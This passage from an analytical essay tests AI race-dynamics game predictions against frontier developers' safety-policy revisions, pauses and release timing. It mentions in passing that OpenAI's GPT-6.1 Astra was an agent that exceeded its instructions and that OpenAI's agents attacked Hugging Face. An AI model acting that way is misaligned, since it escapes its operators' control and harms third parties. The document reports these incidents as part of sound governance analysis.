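Mythos Preview is only a partial example of holding a model back, because Anthropic did deploy it to a chosen few. GPT-6.1 Astra is the better example, but the model's danger is hard to separate from its poor quality. Business customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back.

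These cases show that companies sometimes delay. They bear less on what the games found, because a company player who waited risked losing everything to a rival in the last round. OpenAI already had Astra on the market when it shelved the successor, and it could expect to release other models later. Giving up one launch among many doesn't show that a company would give up the launch that decides the race.

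The games' record is also compatible with occasional delays. Suppose that 40 teams faced the choice independently and none waited (the study gives no count, so the 40 is invented). Even if each team had about a 7% chance of waiting, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that none did. At that rate, developers making twelve major release decisions in a year would have a 59% chance of at least one delay (1 − 0.93¹², using the unrounded rate). One or two delays a year are therefore weak evidence against the more modest claim that developers rarely wait.

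The training pauses have some precedent in the games, since players sometimes paused earlier in a game. The facilitators also thought a "warning shot", a serious but limited accident, might be needed to regain governments' attention. In the summer of 2026, accidents of roughly this kind led the companies themselves to pause training for a time, which the games had not predicted but had not ruled out.

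### Scoring the two periods

The fifth prediction probably fails in its strict form for 2023 to 2025, because OpenAI delayed its open-weight model by three weeks. The evidence supports the modest version well. The five developers released dozens of models, and the two best-known precautions of 2025 did not delay the releases they applied to. But the games deserve very little credit for the modest version, since anyone who watched the industry could see that delays for safety were rare and predict the same.

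Anthropic kept its core promise to pause in its policy throughout those years, so its record doesn't support a prediction that developers would openly withdraw such promises before 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did weaken theirs, through the competitor clauses already scored.

For 2026, the strict version fails more clearly, with one probable counterexample and one partial one. The text of version 3.0 needs a separate score:

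| Change | Weakened? | Triggered by rivalry? | Secret breach, as in prediction 3? | Shared cost, as in prediction 6? | Predicted timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Yes | Yes, provisionally | No | Yes | No |

For now, the answer on rivalry rests on Anthropic's own explanation. The sixth prediction closely matches what happened, because Anthropic made its restraint depend on others and recommended that outside bodies oversee the whole industry. But the company's 2024 clause had already made such a step much easier to foresee. The timing does not match, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels it was worried about, while company players in the games put off safety until the end.

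None of the six predictions describes the combination that occurred in 2026, when the main promise to pause became weaker and actual pauses became more common. One possible explanation is that keeping such a promise could hurt a company more than pausing after an accident. A promise made years ahead can commit it to stopping for an unknown length of time, when its rivals may be about to overtake it. After an accident, the company knows what went wrong and can choose how long to pause. It may also face angry victims, regulators and customers if it doesn't pause.

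If that is right, the pauses of 2026 are poor evidence that developers would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused an accident. The 2023 promise was meant to cover that case by requiring Anthropic to stop when a test indicated danger, before anyone had been harmed.

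## Whether competition caused the changes

The predictions drawn from the games are about rivalry, so a case where a developer weakened a rule for some other reason counts as half a correct prediction at most. Rivalry caused a change if the developer would have kept the rule, or loosened it less, had its rivals been further behind. Nobody can observe what developers would have done in 2025 with slower rivals, so the evidence is indirect.

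### Five explanations

| Explanation | Rules it would change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that delay a release or make it more expensive | As rivals catch up, or shortly before a launch |
| Vague or untestable thresholds | Those on tests and thresholds, in either direction | After testing exposes a problem |
| US policy since January 2025 | Those that counted on government action | After January 2025 |
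| New legal duties | Promises that a regulator could enforce | As a law approaches |
| Changes of staff and leadership | Those that newcomers dislike or that departed staff had defended | After arrivals and departures, at one company at a time |

These explanations can all be true, and some depend on each other. For example, Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for version 3.0, but the lack of regulation matters largely because it leaves rivals free to continue development. A developer without rivals could wait for its safeguards to be ready, whatever the government did.

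Anthropic was also under pressure from the government when it published version 3.0. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the US defense secretary was threatening to cancel the company's contracts or label it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. The dispute concerned different rules, and there is no known evidence that it affected the revision.

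US policy since January 2025 can't explain Anthropic's October 2024 revision, which introduced its competitor clause and longer testing interval. Vague or impractical rules are a better explanation for the longer interval, because Anthropic had struggled to keep to the shorter one.

California, New York and the European Union now expect developers to publish safety frameworks, which could make developers more cautious about what they promise. But Anthropic and OpenAI each address these requirements in a separate document (Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework), which weakens the legal explanation for changes to their main policies. According to GovAI, the companies' frameworks also served as a foundation for these laws.

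Staff changes are a more plausible influence at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling AI much smarter than people, both left in 2024. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left. By the time OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it may have had fewer people inclined to object. But if Leike was right about the company's priorities, commercial pressure partly caused the departures.

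Holden Karnofsky argued for version 3.0 at Anthropic. According to thezvi, he did not work there when the company made its original commitments, and he considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake. A new adviser may therefore have influenced the change, although Dario Amodei was Anthropic's chief executive throughout.

### What the developers said

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the most direct statement about rivals in his "blazing ahead" remark to TIME. He also mentions "the rapid advance of AI" in the longer quotation in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

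Anthropic put less emphasis on rivals in its official explanation, telling City AM that the update reflected "the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal AI regulation". City AM's headline about keeping up with OpenAI was the newspaper's interpretation.

Executives may have reasons to blame competitors, since doing so makes a retreat look unavoidable and supports the case for rules that bind everyone, which Anthropic wants. But Kaplan's remark is more credible because it was awkward for a company that presents itself as unusually careful. thezvi, a critic of the revision, thought competitive pressure was an oversimplified explanation but one that "doesn't seem wrong".

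There is less testimony about the earlier changes. OpenAI mentioned the growing number of companies developing advanced models when it revised its framework in 2025, but no developer said that a rival had led it to narrow a security rule or drop a test.

### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's releases

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. A week later, when American investors were alarmed, Sam Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". According to Nolan, Altman also said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

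OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer changing its timetable because of a rival's model, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so within days. The evidence of a connection to safety is weaker. OpenAI released deep research without a system card six days after Altman's remark, but he had not said which releases he meant, and the tool may already have been scheduled for then. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing, and OpenAI published its new framework.

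R1 could have contributed to the new framework if it led OpenAI to release models earlier, leaving less time for safety work, and OpenAI then changed its rules to fit the shorter schedule. Altman's statement supports only the first step, the earlier releases. No published document shows that OpenAI loosened a rule because it had moved up a release.

Steven Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, announced on the same day as Altman's remark that he had left the company late in 2024. He described "a really bad equilibrium" in which even a responsible developer speeds up because others can cut corners to catch up. His description is close to the 2013 race model, but he left before R1 was released, so he was not there to see OpenAI's response to it.

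The timing of R1's release also makes its effect hard to isolate. The new US administration took office on the day DeepSeek released the model and immediately revoked the previous president's AI executive order. The Paris deadline for safety frameworks was three weeks away. A change in the spring of 2025 could therefore have resulted from competition, politics or both.

### Stricter rules under the same pressure

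Google DeepMind added several requirements to its safety policy in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened some rules in the same revisions that weakened others. Because all three developers compete in the same market, these stricter rules are hard to explain if competition simply weakened safety policies.

Developers gave up more for safety in 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that its new safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour "slow the pace of model releases". It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

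On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If any of those models was ready for release, the pause is another counterexample to the prediction that nobody delays deployment.

These decisions show that competition did not always determine the outcome, but they do not rule out that it had an effect. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the accident may have outweighed the commercial pressure. Anthropic paused two months after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had less reason to fear that OpenAI would overtake it during the pause. That fits the race model, which predicts more caution when a close rival slows down.

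Competition can also make policies stricter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes an opposing "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Anthropic also says its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

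Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he doesn't name a company that changed a rule for this reason. But the mechanism is plausible. Competition for staff and reputation could strengthen one rule while competition to release first weakens another. The games' findings about companies mostly concern competition over release dates.

### Whether revisions followed rivals' releases

If rivals' launches trigger revisions, revisions should follow soon after launches more often than they would by chance. The table covers the six revisions by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between 2023 and 2025, and counts releases by the other four developers in the comparison.

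| Revision | Latest major release by a rival | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 15 October 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 33 |
| Google DeepMind, 4 February 2025 | OpenAI deep research, 2 February 2025 | 2 |
| Anthropic, 31 March 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 6 |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | Meta Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | 10 |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | OpenAI o3, 16 April 2025 | 28 |
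| Google DeepMind, 22 September 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 46 |

The average gap is 21 days. If the four rivals each released a major model at the same regular interval, on unrelated schedules, the average time since the latest release on a random day would be one-fifth of that interval. That gives 12 days if each rival releases every 60 days, 18 days for 90 and 24 days for 120. The real gaps are no shorter than chance would produce, so this test shows no clustering.

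The test could easily miss a real effect. It covers only six revisions, and a broader definition of "major" would shorten some of the gaps. The delay between a rival's release and a response is also unknown. Two days is too short to draft and approve a new framework, but OpenAI could have done so in the eleven weeks after Altman's remark. If the test allowed a delay of three months, every revision in the table would count as a response.

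Adding the 2026 revisions would not help much in judging whether competition caused the changes. Anthropic lists five versions between February and July 2026, on average 34 days apart. Revisions were so frequent that one would have followed soon after almost any rival's launch, even if the launch had no influence on it.

### Whether developers changed the same clauses

If competition caused the changes, developers under similar pressure should have weakened similar rules. The competitor clauses fit this best, since four of the five developers had some version of one by April 2025. However, xAI, apparently the exception, was also competing hard. Williams and colleagues also found such clauses in only six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025, although they may have missed some.

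It is not very surprising that four out of five developers adopted such a clause. If each independently had a 50% chance of adopting one, at least four would do so 19% of the time. The developers also did not really decide independently. Marginal risk was already a familiar idea in nuclear energy and transport, and it was becoming more popular in AI. The clause may have spread because companies found the argument convincing, or because another company had made it respectable.

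The developers agreed less on other subjects. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, while Google DeepMind added it to its own. Anthropic reduced its protection against insiders three months after Google DeepMind introduced recommended levels of security. If competition influenced these changes, it did not lead the companies to adopt the same rules.

But the developers may have faced different degrees of pressure, which could explain why their changes differed. Google and Meta have large, profitable businesses outside AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models. With five developers and no agreed measure of the pressure on each, this test cannot separate the two possibilities.

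### Whether the stated reasons match the changes

A developer's explanation is more believable if it accounts for the particular rule that changed.

| Change | Stated reason | Does it match the new text? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, longer testing interval | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough testing | Yes |
| Anthropic, next-level tests | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Partly; it could still have defined tests for each threshold in advance |
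| Anthropic, insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | Partly; an insider could publish the weights |
| OpenAI, competitor clause | It clarifies the focus on marginal risk | Poorly; the old text made no comparison with rivals |
| OpenAI, persuasion | Other policies cover it | Partly; investigations of misuse start after release |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned models | None in the announcement | No reason to compare |
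| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Ambiguous thresholds, politics and requirements too hard to meet alone | Partly; the new duty to delay depends on rivals |

In Version 3.0, the most revealing case, Anthropic moved the duty to pause to an appendix it titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Competition explains this better than ambiguous thresholds do. If ambiguity had been the main problem, Anthropic could have rewritten the thresholds and kept the duty.

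Rivalry also partly explains why the requirements are difficult for one company to meet alone, because a company without competitors can wait for a safeguard that merely takes a long time to develop. Security against the most capable state hackers is the exception.

A poor match shows that an explanation is incomplete, but the missing reason need not be competition, since companies also write careless change logs. Competition can also play a part when the match is good. For example, a longer testing interval may allow better tests and also free staff to prepare the next release.

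On this evidence, rivalry triggered the change in version 3.0, since Kaplan's statement and the new text both support this. Rivalry also seems to have triggered OpenAI's competitor clause, since OpenAI cited the growing number of developers and wrote a rule about them. It is unclear whether rivalry led to the other weakened rules and the missing safety documents. Anthropic's insider change and OpenAI's reduced testing of fine-tuned models are therefore not full hits for the fourth prediction, although they fit it in form and timing.

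### Why the games cannot settle the question

Players raced and neglected safety, but the rules and victory conditions of Intelligence Rising already encouraged companies to race. The players' haste therefore mainly shows that they understood the rules. Real developers may not face the same rewards, so the game results don't establish that competition explains the unclear cases too.

The designers also chose a pace of AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly so that players would consider the possibility of rapid change. They later found this pace surprisingly accurate, but it left players less time for safety work.

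The facilitators also influenced the game during play by deciding on the spot whether unusual actions succeeded. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, they acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They also write that their experience of the game convinced them that changing developers' incentives is crucial. They may well be right, but they had chosen the incentives in the game themselves.

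The study also had no comparison group. Every game had competing companies, so nobody can tell how the same players would have treated safety without a close rival. The study describes a kind of exercise that could test this, the "alternative conditions" game, in which organisers vary the circumstances to see how decisions change. They could give some company players a rival one month behind and others a rival three years behind, then count how many in each group delay deployment.

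Such an experiment would need many games. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of companies with a distant rival delay and 20% of those with a close rival do. The organisers would need about 39 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 78 games in total, compared with 43 in the study.

The designers can reply that the rules do not determine the outcome. They call the action space "broad" and "unbounded", so a company player can always choose to stop. In almost every game, at least one actor championed safety. The facilitators also note that at least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge, which they believe made the actions more realistic. In the early version, before the designers formalised the victory conditions, players had already put nearly everything into more advanced technology.

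The early games are the strongest part of this reply because they suggest that the formal victory conditions did not create the race by themselves. But the same people designed and ran those games, and the players already had competing roles. An open action space lets players choose restraint, but restraint still puts them at the same disadvantage in the game.

The players' expertise also adds less to the games' value as evidence than it seems to. In 14 of the 39 games, the facilitators could confirm only that at least a couple of players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. More importantly, an expert who already believes that competition erodes safety will probably play a company that way. Most groups came to the game by word of mouth, through circles interested in AI strategy and risk, where that belief was common. Their games may therefore have reflected the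 belief rather than tested it.
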